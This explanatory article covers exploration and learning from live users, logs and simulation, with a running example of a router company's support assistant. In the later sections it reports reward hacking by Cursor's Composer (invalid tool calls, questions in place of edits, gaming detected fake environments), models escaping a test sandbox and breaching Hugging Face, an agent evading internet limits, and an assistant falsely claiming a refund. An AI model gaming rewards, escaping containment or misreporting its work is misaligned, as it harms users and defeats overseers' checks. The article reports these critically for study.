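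A later trial in the UK assigned 93 infants to ECMO and 92 to conventional treatment, according to *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009). *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that, in a review of four trials, 77% of infants survived with ECMO and 44% without it. The Michigan team was therefore right about ECMO, but its trial had not settled the question. The controversy is the main reason researchers made little use of such adaptive designs for the next 20 years, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020).

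Pawel and Held also simulated many trials, recording how patients fared during each trial and how accurate its conclusions were. Methods that quickly began assigning more patients to the treatment that looked better, including Thompson sampling, usually had more successes but gave more biased estimates and less reliable confidence intervals. But when the first 50 patients had equal chances of each treatment and one treatment was much better, shifting assignments faster afterwards raised the success rate with little effect on the reliability of the confidence intervals. The router company could also start with equal allocation, but more of its early customers would then get the worse instructions.

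## How does exploring on live users differ from exploring in simulation or from logs?

Suppose the router company is considering a third set of instructions, C, for restoring a dropped connection. It can give C to customers and see what happens, try it on simulated customers and routers, or look for it in the records of past chats. Only live use puts customers at risk during the test, but testing in simulation or from records can miss errors that customers run into later.

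| | Live users | Simulation | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a mistake | The user | Nobody, if the simulation is sealed | Nobody, until the company acts on the estimate |
| Can the state be reset? | Rarely | Yes | No, because the events are over |
| Affordable trials | As many as users will tolerate | As many as the computing budget allows | Only those on record |
| Do people react and remember? | Yes | Only as the program makes them | Only their reactions to the old policy are on record |
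| Errors that stay hidden | Late harms and harms the reward signal misses | Differences between simulated and real behaviour | Results of options the old policy rarely or never chose |

If C ends in a factory reset, a simulation can instantly restore the router's settings and try again. A real customer has to re-enter her settings, and she may not trust the assistant the next time her connection drops. If she doesn't, her next visit won't test the assistant under the same conditions as her first.

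### Modelling error

A simulation is a program that calculates how the world would respond to each choice the system makes. Modelling error is the difference between the calculated response and the real one. Suppose C restores 70% of real connections but 95% of simulated ones, because the simulated routers lack a fault that is common in older models. A restores 90% in both. Running a million simulated trials instead of 100 would make the company's estimate of 95% for C more precise. Extra trials reduce random error but not modelling error, so C would still look better than A.

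Training can make this worse, because a system that searches thousands of options for the highest simulated reward is likely to pick one whose reward the simulation overestimates. If the company then gives everyone C instead of A, about 20 more customers in every hundred fail to reconnect, until live results correct the estimate.

A computer is fairly easy to simulate, because the developer can run a copy of the same software and restore it after each trial. But small differences between the copy and a real machine can matter. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's programming model Composer 2, said the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. He gave no figures for how often this happens.

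In Cassano's account, the bad behaviour appears in the simulation, where developers can at least see it. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would be more dangerous for users, because it would pass every simulated trial, and running more trials in the same environment wouldn't reveal the problem.

Users are harder to simulate because developers can't run a copy of a customer. Cursor gives this as a reason for training on live users. A simulation of a customer asking for help with her router has to include what she knows about it, how she describes the fault, how many failed suggestions she will tolerate and whether she comes back next week.

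### How simulated users differ from people

Developers now often use language models to simulate customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for *agents*, which are language models that can take actions such as changing a booking. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an order or booking a flight. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks. The agent was the same throughout.

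The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing customers, reaching 77.8% with some. Differences in how people and models wrote may explain the gap. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to supply more details at once and were less likely to accuse the agent of anything. An agent that practises on them gets little experience with customers who are vague or annoyed.

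Making the simulated customers more realistic was difficult. The study included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or talk like people. The agent did worse with these models than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. They also rewrote one general-purpose model's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

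A simulation also has to supply the reward signal. τ-bench scores a conversation as 1 or 0, mainly by checking whether the agent left the database in the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that scored 0, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that scored 1. Some of this disagreement may be because people couldn't see a mistake in the database. Even so, an agent trained to raise this score would often learn from scores its customers disagreed with.

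The result also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then chose 18 of these tasks, from easy to hard, for people to try. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, but it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with people. Chance may explain part of the difference on the hardest tasks, because the researchers classed them as hardest because of those same five failures. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

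The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed fewer tasks for the second group, 39.4% compared with 50.6%. A developer who tested only on simulated customers could easily miss these differences.

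The people in both studies were role-playing, with no real refund or flight at stake, so actual customers may differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did.

### When the simulation isn't sealed

Simulation protects people from harm only if the system inside it can't reach anything real. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment for a cybersecurity test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Apparently nobody noticed for days. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, blames decisions about the test's set-up. The models' safety filters were turned off for the exercise, and the environment was less isolated than assumed.

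A similar failure happened during training. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

Both cases show how a simulation can lose the advantages listed for it in the table. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test, and resetting the test environment could not undo what had happened outside it. Neither case involved a deployed product learning from customers, and the break-in happened during an evaluation, so it isn't evidence that an update made a system worse.

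A much less capable system could cause the same kind of trouble. If the router company's assistant practised on invented customers but had a working login to the real payment system, the refunds it issued while practising would pay out real money. Lorica advises companies to give deployed agents narrow network access and to enforce permissions outside the model, and the same precautions make sense for an agent in training.

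### Estimating a new policy from logs

Logs come from real people, so they don't require simulated customers, but those people were responding to the old policy. Estimating how a new policy would perform from such data is called off-policy evaluation.

Suppose record i contains the customer's situation xᵢ, the instructions aᵢ that she got, and the result rᵢ, which is 1 if her connection came back and 0 if it didn't. It also contains pᵢ, the probability with which the old policy chose those instructions for her, known as the *propensity*. The new policy would have chosen them with probability π(aᵢ|xᵢ). With n records, the *inverse-propensity estimate* of the new policy's average result is:

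V = (1/n) × [sum over all records of rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ]

Each result therefore counts for more if the new policy would choose those instructions more often than the old one did. To see why this works, take a customer in situation x and let r(x, a) be the average result of giving her instructions a. The old policy does this with probability p(a|x). Averaged over everything the old policy might have chosen, her record contributes:

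Σₐ p(a|x) × r(x, a) × π(a|x) / p(a|x) = Σₐ π(a|x) × r(x, a)

The old probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the average result she would get under the new policy. This works only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every option that the new policy might choose.

Now suppose the old policy gave C to a random 2% of 10,000 visitors, and the company wants to know how often C would work if everyone got it. The estimate leaves out the other 9,800 records because the new policy would never choose what those visitors received. Each of the 200 results for C gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. If C worked for 140 of the 200, the estimated success rate is 140 × 50 / 10,000 = 70%.

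Each success moves this estimate by half a percentage point, so chance has a large effect. The 95% margin of error is about 11.5 points either way, compared with 0.9 if all 10,000 visitors had received C. Part of the margin comes from luck in how many visitors got C. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 10,000 removes that part and leaves a margin of about 6 points. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, warn that the estimate is especially variable when propensities are small. If C's propensity were 0.02% instead of 2%, the company would have about two results for C, each with a weight of 5,000.

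Longer interactions make the problem worse because the weights for successive choices are multiplied together. If the new policy makes two choices in a row that the old one made 2% of the time each, independently, only about four of 10,000 conversations will contain both, and each of those will have a weight of 2,500.

Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If none of the 200 visitors who got C had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. The other 9,800 visits don't lower that bound because they didn't involve C.

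If the old policy never gave C to anyone, every term in the sum is zero and the formula returns 0%, even if C works perfectly. The company can't evaluate C from the logs without a further assumption. It could assume, for instance, that C works about as well as A because they differ in only one step, but that brings back modelling error. The same gap can affect one group of users even when the overall figures look fine. If only owners of new routers ever got C, the logs contain no data on how it works on refurbished ones.

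The recorded probabilities also have to be right. Suppose 1% of visitors got C, but the log lists its probability as 2%. Each result for C then gets a weight of 50 instead of 100, so the estimate is about 35% instead of 70%, and a larger log won't correct the error.

Jagerman and colleagues consider learning from logs safe for users because the new policy serves nobody while it is being learned. Some release checks use estimates from logs to determine when a new policy can go live, but the policy may keep learning after its release.

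### Why a policy trained on logs can get worse when it goes live

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that with most methods for training a policy on recorded data, performance drops when live learning begins.

One cause is how a system learns to make several choices in a row. For each choice, it estimates the total reward that will follow. After acting, it updates that estimate using the immediate reward plus its estimate of future reward from the new situation. If that situation never appeared in the logs, the estimate of future reward may be close to arbitrary.

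*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example, adapted here to the router assistant. Suppose the assistant has correctly learned from logs to recommend a restart. The logs contain no factory resets, and it happens to have a very high estimate of the value of the situation that follows one. After it tries a reset, this estimate makes resetting look like a good choice, so it starts recommending resets to other customers. It eventually learns that a restart is better, but by then those customers have lost their settings.

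Developers can guard against this by training the system to give low estimates to choices missing from the logs, as the widely used method conservative Q-learning (CQL) does. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that when live learning starts, the system can reach unfamiliar situations and use their low estimates in its updates, which lowers its estimates for good choices too. They call this a "downward spiral". By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost what it learned from the logs.

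A simple bandit avoids both problems because each interaction ends after one choice, so there is no later situation to estimate.

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in success rate on a simulated robot arm that does kitchen tasks such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. "Live" learning here meant acting in the simulated kitchen, so nobody was at risk. After training on recorded data with CQL, the robot succeeded 70% of the time. It then learned only from new experience. Its success rate fell to zero within the first 100,000 steps and was only 44% after 400,000.

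Mixing the old recordings into the new training data often softens the drop. Zhou, Peng and colleagues found that this also slows later learning, and storing and reusing a large dataset is expensive. Collecting more recordings beforehand may not help. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) gave a system enough data to learn an optimal policy, but live training still quickly undid what it had learned. They suggest that training on recordings and training live lead to different good policies, and that live training has to pass through much worse policies to reach the better one.

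Several methods reduce the drop or speed up the recovery. Zhou, Peng and colleagues let the frozen policy collect a small amount of live data before any updates begin. On a real robot arm inserting a block with pegs into matching holes, their method raised successes from 13 in 20 attempts to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of data collection. But when Cho and colleagues ran the same method in the simulated kitchen, the success rate fell from 73% to about 5% before climbing to 93%.

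Cho and colleagues instead penalise the live policy for moving away from the one trained on recordings, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and gradually reduce the penalty to zero. On the kitchen task, the success rate rose from 70% to 100%. Its largest drop below the starting level averaged 6 percentage points in the first 100,000 steps and 15 over the full 400,000. Across six simulated tasks, the average drop in the first 100,000 steps was 12 points, compared with 24 to 47 for the five other methods tested. However, on a door-opening task, every method's success rate fell to zero at some point. Staying close to the old policy also helps only if that policy is good. In two harder tests, the method brought no improvement.

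de Lara and Shkurti change the earlier training on recordings, so that live training can continue from it without first passing through worse policies. Performance rose without an initial drop in all six of their simulated tasks. In four of them, regret was 34% to 58% lower than with the best alternative. They did keep the recordings, which supplied half the data for each live update.

It is hard to predict which method will suit a new system. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, report that a method that works well in one setting can fail completely in another. They propose checking whether the trained policy or the recorded data performs better, then choosing a method that protects the better one. The results strongly matched this rule's predictions in 45 of 63 cases and contradicted them in three.

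Avoiding the drop can also mean giving up most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that cautious methods largely prevented the drop but learned slowly, while a faster method's performance fell sharply before it improved. They give the example of a hospital's heating system, where a temporary drop can be unacceptable because patients shouldn't be left cold while a controller learns to save energy.

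One compromise is to let the old policy handle the start of each task and the learning policy handle the end, where a mistake has less time to cause further trouble. The learning policy then takes over more of the task as results improve. The original method needs a setting for how readily to hand over control, and the best value depends on how good the old policy is. In a hospital, finding that value by trial and error would mean experimenting on patients. Wang and colleagues instead use off-policy evaluation to decide when to hand over more control. In simulated walking and running tasks, their version improved about as much as the fast method, with a much smaller drop in performance.

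## How much does exploration cost users, and which users pay?

How much exploration harms a user depends partly on how easily she can ignore it. If the router company's assistant suggests a repair that may not work, the customer has to try it to find out. But a viewer whose streaming service shows her a row of five films, including one she may not like, can pick one of the other four.

*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) reports an early direct measurement of how much exploration harms users. The researchers asked more than 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. Participants could save films to a shortlist, and a panel with five slots recommended more films based on that shortlist. The researchers filled between zero and five of the slots with random films instead. Most real systems would choose more carefully,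 but the researchers wanted to see the worst harm exploration could do, according to their own account of the study, Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*.

When the panel included one or two random films, participants reported no significant change in how relevant, helpful or transparent the recommendations were, but they rated them significantly lower on all three when it included many. A few random films also hardly changed how much people interacted with the panel, while a larger number sharply reduced it. This hurts the operator too, because a panel that people ignore produces little data to learn from.

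The non-significant change could still be real, because the study split about 600 people across six conditions, and roughly 100 people per condition is too few to detect a small loss. If one random film made one user in a hundred give up, this study would probably not have detected it, but a service with a million users would lose 10,000 of them. Each participant also chose only one film, so the study doesn't show whether people would tire of seeing a random film in every panel. The result also doesn't carry over to a system that gives one answer at a time, such as the router assistant, which fills its only slot with the untested option when it explores.

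### What users get back

The film study measured only the immediate harm. Su and colleagues tried to measure the later benefit on their short-video platform, which serves billions of people. They note that ordinary tests of exploration often find a neutral or negative effect on engagement, partly because these tests miss benefits that come late or reach both the test and control groups. The benefit is also hard to detect in a small test. If 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, each new video gets about a twentieth of the exposure it would get if everyone explored, so few extra videos find an audience and there is hardly any benefit to measure. If those users explore only 5% of the videos, each of those videos gets as much exposure as it would if everyone explored the whole catalogue.

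With users and videos split in this way, exploration raised the number of videos that reached a large audience within three months. The increase was 48% for videos with more than 10,000 positive interactions, 51% for those with more than a million and 54% for those with more than ten million. The increase was similar at every level, so exploration doesn't seem to have promoted only videos with limited appeal. Some of the increase came from creators, who produced more successful videos when the system explored.

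In a four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid videos from users to test whether a larger supply of successful videos makes viewers happier. Each affected user lost a fixed, randomly chosen part of the catalogue, and different users lost different parts, so no video disappeared from the platform. The number of satisfied daily users fell significantly. The decline grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos able to find an audience.

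From this, Su and colleagues hypothesize that adding such videos would make users more satisfied. This step is indirect, because the experiment removed videos, while exploration adds them. Losing videos that suit them could affect users more than gaining the same number in a catalogue that already has billions. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the proportional relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows.

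A separate six-week test provides more direct evidence. It used a *neural linear bandit*, which adds a form of Thompson sampling to an existing ranking model. The model predicts whether a user will finish each video. The bandit then ranks the videos by random draws that vary more when the prediction is less certain, so a video with little data sometimes ranks high. The test compared 0.3% of traffic ranked this way with another 0.3% on the normal system.

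The number of satisfied daily users was higher with the bandit. Positive interactions with recent videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. A richer catalogue can't explain much of this gain, because 0.3% of users have little effect on a catalogue they share with everyone else. Su and colleagues suggest that the bandit helped people discover new interests and that viewers of short videos like fresh material. The test therefore shows that exploration can benefit the users who do the exploring, at least where they enjoy novelty, which customers waiting for an internet repair probably don't.

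### When one group's data changes another group's service

Some users can lose even when users gain on average, and their loss can depend on who else uses the system. Raghavan and colleagues call this effect a *group externality*. They compare a minority's regret when the system serves everyone with its regret when the system serves the minority alone. If the first is higher, the majority's presence has harmed the minority.

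Their example is a navigation service with two bridges. Suppose it has a million drivers, of whom 950,000 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Of the other 50,000, 47,500 can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 can use either, so the service can choose a bridge only for those 2,500. On the better bridge, 50% of drivers arrive on time, compared with 49.9% on the worse one.

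The service uses an upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to each option's score that is larger when the option has less data. By the end, the service has at least 950,000 results for the top bridge and about 50,000 for the bottom one. Under the UCB1 formula, the bonus is about 0.5 percentage points for the top bridge and 2.4 for the bottom one. The bridges themselves differ by only 0.1 points, so the bottom bridge's larger bonus outweighs any difference in quality, and the service sends most of the 2,500 over the bottom bridge. If it served only the minority, it would have far more data on the bottom bridge than on the top one and would send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts them if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom one is.

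Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two outcomes. In their example, the gap between the bridges is 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. This gap is so small that even the full set of results doesn't reliably show which bridge is better, so any algorithm that does well in one case does badly in the other. When the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a fixed limit if the minority is alone, but grows in proportion to √T if the majority is present.

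But the harm in this example is small. Even if all 2,500 drivers took the worse bridge, only 2.5 more would be late on average. With 100 million drivers, the figure would be 25. The proof shows that more data can make a group's service worse, but not that the loss is large in practice.

Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. If the gap were fixed, the allowances would become too small to matter once enough drivers had used the service. Drivers with no choice of bridge would then supply data on both bridges, and the majority could only help. This doesn't help drivers who use the service before then. Raghavan and colleagues found that the harm nearly disappears early on under greedy learning if users' features vary enough.

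### Free riding

The users who supply the data may also not be the ones who benefit from it. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, study learners that can watch each other. The regret of a learner on its own grows at least logarithmically over time, but a *free rider* that watches another learner can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs.

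Suppose a rival company sells the same routers and faces the same choice between instructions A and B. If it can see the first company's choices and their results, it can use them as its own test data. Seeing only how often the first company uses each set of instructions may be enough, because a competent learner eventually chooses the best option nearly all the time. The rival can then copy the set used most. Jung and colleagues mention paid services that already let advertisers track where their competitors' advertisements run.

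Free riding is harder when the best option varies from person to person. The free rider then needs to know the other learners' characteristics as well as their results. Its own characteristics also have to be a suitable combination of theirs, so someone with unusual needs can't rely on other people's tests.

One group of users can free ride on another group in the same system without taking any action. In the earlier example from Baek and Farias, the policy with the lowest total regret tests the shared 70% option only on group A, whose best option works 80% of the time, and not on group B, whose best option works 90% of the time.

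An upper confidence bound algorithm tests the 70% option almost entirely on group A, even though nobody programmed it to treat the groups differently. While the option goes untested, its score, which includes an allowance for missing data, slowly rises. When the score passes 80%, the option looks best for group A, so someone in group A gets it. The new result shrinks the allowance, and the score falls again. The score almost never reaches 90%, the level at which the option would look best for group B, so group B almost never gets it.

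Baek and Farias prove a general version of this. If one group's best option is worse than every other group's, a policy that minimises total regret gives that group no long-run benefit from sharing data, because its regret grows as fast as if it had learned alone. The group with the best option available benefits the most.

### Sharing the burden

As an alternative, Baek and Farias use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for dividing the gains from cooperation. For each group, they calculate how much lower its regret is with shared data than it would be if the group learned alone. They then choose the policy that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

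maximise (gain of group 1) × (gain of group 2) × … × (gain of group G)

If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution avoids leaving a group with nothing whenever every group could gain something. Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions:

- No group could gain more without another gaining less.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Measuring a group's gains in different units doesn't change the outcome.
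- Removing possible outcomes that the solution didn't choose doesn't change it either.

Their algorithm applies this to a bandit by repeatedly estimating what share of each option's tests each group should take. It gives a person an option that needs testing only if her group has not yet taken its share, and otherwise gives her the option that currently looks best for her.

They calculated the effect for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients to build a model that chooses a low, medium or high dose. Regret is the expected number of extra patients who get the wrong dose range. The table shows the long-run value of regret divided by the natural logarithm of the number of patients, for three racial groups that the study labels A, B and C.

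| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

The last two policies have almost the same total regret but divide it very differently. Under the policy with the lowest total, group C bears 90% of the regret and is only slightly better off than it would be alone. Compared with that policy, Nash bargaining lowers group C's regret by 24% and raises the total by 1%. Most of the regret removed from group C shifts to group B, whose regret more than quadruples but is still only a third of what it would be alone.

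People could disagree about whether this division is fair. Group C still bears 68% of the regret, partly because the method measures each group's gain relative to the regret it would have had alone. Someone who thinks the burden should be equal, or should fall on those best able to bear it, would choose a different rule. The model also used race to divide the burden, though not to predict the dose, so two patients with the same recorded medical features could get different doses because of their race. Baek and Farias say that whether a "fair" policy is desirable depends on the application.

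The results are calculations from records, and no patient received a dose from either policy. The fair policy can also give up much more than 1% of the total benefit from pooling data. For warfarin, Baek and Farias found that it gave up 0.8% when they grouped patients by race and 6.1% when they grouped them by age. In randomly generated problems, the median share given up was between 1.5% and 7.3%. But in problems where one group could use every option and each of the others could use only two, the median was between 33% and 52%.

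### Exploring while a rival competes for users

Users who get poor service during exploration may leave. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulates a market with two firms to see how this affects a firm's choice of algorithm. A firm's reputation is the average result of its last 100 users, and each new user goes to the firm with the higher reputation. The firms can use a greedy algorithm, Thompson sampling, or an algorithm that explores at random 5% of the time.

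Suppose two router companies both restore 80% of connections. One of them gives 10 of its last 100 customers untested instructions that work half the time. Its average falls to 77%, so the next customer goes to its rival, and only the rival learns from that customer. Without new customers, the exploring company can't repair its reputation and has to wait until its rival has a run of bad luck. Aridor and colleagues call the extreme form of this a "death spiral", in which a firm loses users, learns more slowly, and then loses more users.

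The simulations provided strong evidence of this effect. When both firms started together, competition favoured the greedy algorithm, although Thompson sampling performs much better in the long run without a rival. A firm that entered late had even more reason to be greedy. A firm that entered before its rival had more reason to use a better algorithm, because it could explore while users had no alternative. Users did best overall when one firm had this head start.

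Competition is harsher in the model than it usually is in real markets. Real customers don't all switch at once over a small difference in average quality, and many stay with a firm out of habit or because of price. When Aridor and colleagues assigned enough users to firms at random, better algorithms won again. The simulations still show a harm that regret alone doesn't include. A firm can lose by exploring even when its users as a whole would gain, and a market of greedy firms can leave everyone with a mediocre option.

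### Getting users to explore willingly

On many platforms, users choose for themselves. A restaurant site can recommend an untried restaurant, but the diner decides where to eat. If each diner sees every past review and picks the restaurant that looks best, the diners together act like a greedy algorithm. A few bad early reviews can then keep people away from a good restaurant permanently.

Earlier research proposed giving each user a recommendation without showing the reviews it was based on. This works in theory if users trust the system and reason correctly about why it recommended something. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues think real users may be reluctant to follow such recommendations, and propose showing each user a selection of past results instead (*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, 2018, last revised March 2026).

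Before any results come in, the platform decides which earlier users' results each person will see, so it can't select only the favorable ones. A user who sees an earlier user's result also sees everything that earlier user saw. She can therefore interpret the results without wondering what hidden information led earlier users to their choices.

In the simplest version, the platform divides its early users into small "focus groups". Each member sees only the results of earlier members of their group. By chance, one group has bad experiences with the first restaurant and switches to the second, while another group does the opposite. Nobody has to choose a restaurant that looks worse to them, yet the groups together produce data on both. Later users see all the results.

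The regret of this version grows roughly as T^(2/3), like that of explore-then-commit. Another version, which passes results between groups in several stages, comes close to the best possible rate of √T. These are long-run rates, and the early stage can include many users. By the theorem's formula, a million users would require about 24,000 focus groups. If each group had ten members, nearly a quarter of all users would see only a handful of reviews.

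The proofs hold even if users are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic, but users must form estimates close to the averages they see and be willing to consider an option with no reviews. The model also assumes that every option succeeds between a third and two thirds of the time. Immorlica and colleagues have in mind small-stakes choices, such as films and restaurants. The method wouldn't work for the router assistant as it stands, because the assistant chooses the instructions. The company would have to show customers the record of both sets of instructions and let them choose.

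Users explore willingly under this scheme, but with less information than the platform has. A focus group member may choose a restaurant she would have avoided if she had seen the other groups' reviews. Whether she has agreed to take part in an experiment depends on what else the platform told her.

### Is exploration an experiment on people?

In a 2016 paper, Bird and colleagues treat exploration on users as a form of experimentation. Raghavan and colleagues cite that paper for the concern that some people may bear too much of the burden and get too little of the benefit. Aridor and colleagues note that online platforms regularly compare versions of their products by testing them on users.

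An operator can defend this practice by pointing out that a company doesn't normally ask permission before choosing instructions for its customers. It could give everyone A or everyone B without testing either. Giving A to some customers and B to others gives each customer something they might have got anyway, and it lets the company learn which is better.

This argument is convincing when the company has no reason to prefer either option, but less so once it has results. In the earlier example, after A has worked for 90 of 100 users and B for 80 of 100, Thompson sampling still gives B to about one user in 40. The company wouldn't switch everyone to B with those results. Its data suggest that A would serve these users better, but it gives them B anyway, partly to improve the service for others. That is a good reason to call it an experiment on the users who get B, even if their expected loss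 is small.

The operator's best reply is that a customer who is tested on also benefits from tests on other people. Suppose customers had to choose a policy before knowing when their connections would fail. In the example with instructions A and B, choosing UCB1 instead of the greedy assistant would cut a customer's risk of an extra failure from at least 0.8% to about 0.025%, so she would have good reason to accept a small chance of being a test case.

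Real customers don't all face the same odds. In the warfarin calculation, group C bore most of the regret and got little in return. Customers also differ in what they stand to lose. A failed repair might waste ten minutes of one customer's time and cut off another's medical alarm. Comparing outcomes with a frozen group gives an estimate of the average loss, but it doesn't show whether either customer would have accepted it. Even a customer who would have agreed hasn't consented if nobody asked her.

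Asking people for permission before every test would annoy them, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If the company lets people opt out, those who do become free riders, who benefit from tests on everyone else. If mostly owners of refurbished routers opt out, the assistant will learn little about what works for them. But the extra burden on those who stay can be small. The Lai-Robbins bound requires about 310 showings of B per million customers. If a fifth of customers opted out, the same 310 showings would be spread over 800,000 people, and each person's chance of being chosen would rise from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 2,600.

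Exploration is easiest to defend as ordinary product testing when a user can see the untested option, ignore it and lose almost nothing, as with one unfamiliar film in a panel of five. It is hardest to defend in a case like an experimental factory reset, because the customer can't undo it and how much it harms her depends on facts that only she knows. Whatever the law requires, the assistant could tell her before the reset that it is trying something less proven, that she will lose her settings, and that she can choose the usual restart instead.

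## What goes wrong when users' reactions become the lessons?

Suppose a customer asks the router company's assistant to refund a faulty router. The payment system rejects the refund, but the assistant tells her it is on its way. She can see only the message, so she gives it a thumbs-up. The log records a reward of 1, and that night's training makes the same reply more likely for the next customer.

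The company wanted to train the assistant to serve the customer's interest, which was to get her money back, but it had only the number in its log. That number reflects her interest only if she notices whether she was helped, her words or actions show what she noticed, and the log captures them. Here the first step failed because she couldn't see the payment system. The second can fail when a customer notices a failure but thanks the assistant for trying, or leaves without a word. The third fails if she complains by phone and the company trains only on chats, because the complaint then doesn't affect the reward.

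A reply can also please a customer while harming her. If she doesn't want to change a leaked password, she may give a higher rating to an assistant that agrees she doesn't need to. Her rating is sincere and accurately logged, but training on it would make the assistant worse at protecting her.

### Keypresses and edits as rewards

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, has a short chain. The programmer sees each suggestion and either presses Tab to accept it or rejects it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

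0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training discourages suggestions that programmers would probably reject.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its model and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and reject fewer. But they can still accept code that contains a mistake and find the mistake a week later, too late to affect the reward.

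Cursor's other model, Composer, does longer jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing code, so no single keypress shows whether it did well. Jackson and colleagues' post on Composer describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, from people's use of the current checkpoint. It converts their responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the tests show no significant regressions. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

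Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or a description of the comparison group's version. The effects may also be small. If one message in ten expressed dissatisfaction before, and 3.13% is a relative change, users sent about three fewer such messages per thousand.

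The post also describes two cases of reward hacking. Composer works by issuing *tool calls*, requests for software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, but an invalid call removes the example, so Composer receives no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

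The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to return to editing, however often it asked. The share of responses with edits started to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

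Tab's reward is also zero for doing nothing, but it avoids this problem because Cursor deliberately chose the 25% threshold that determines when doing nothing is better.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

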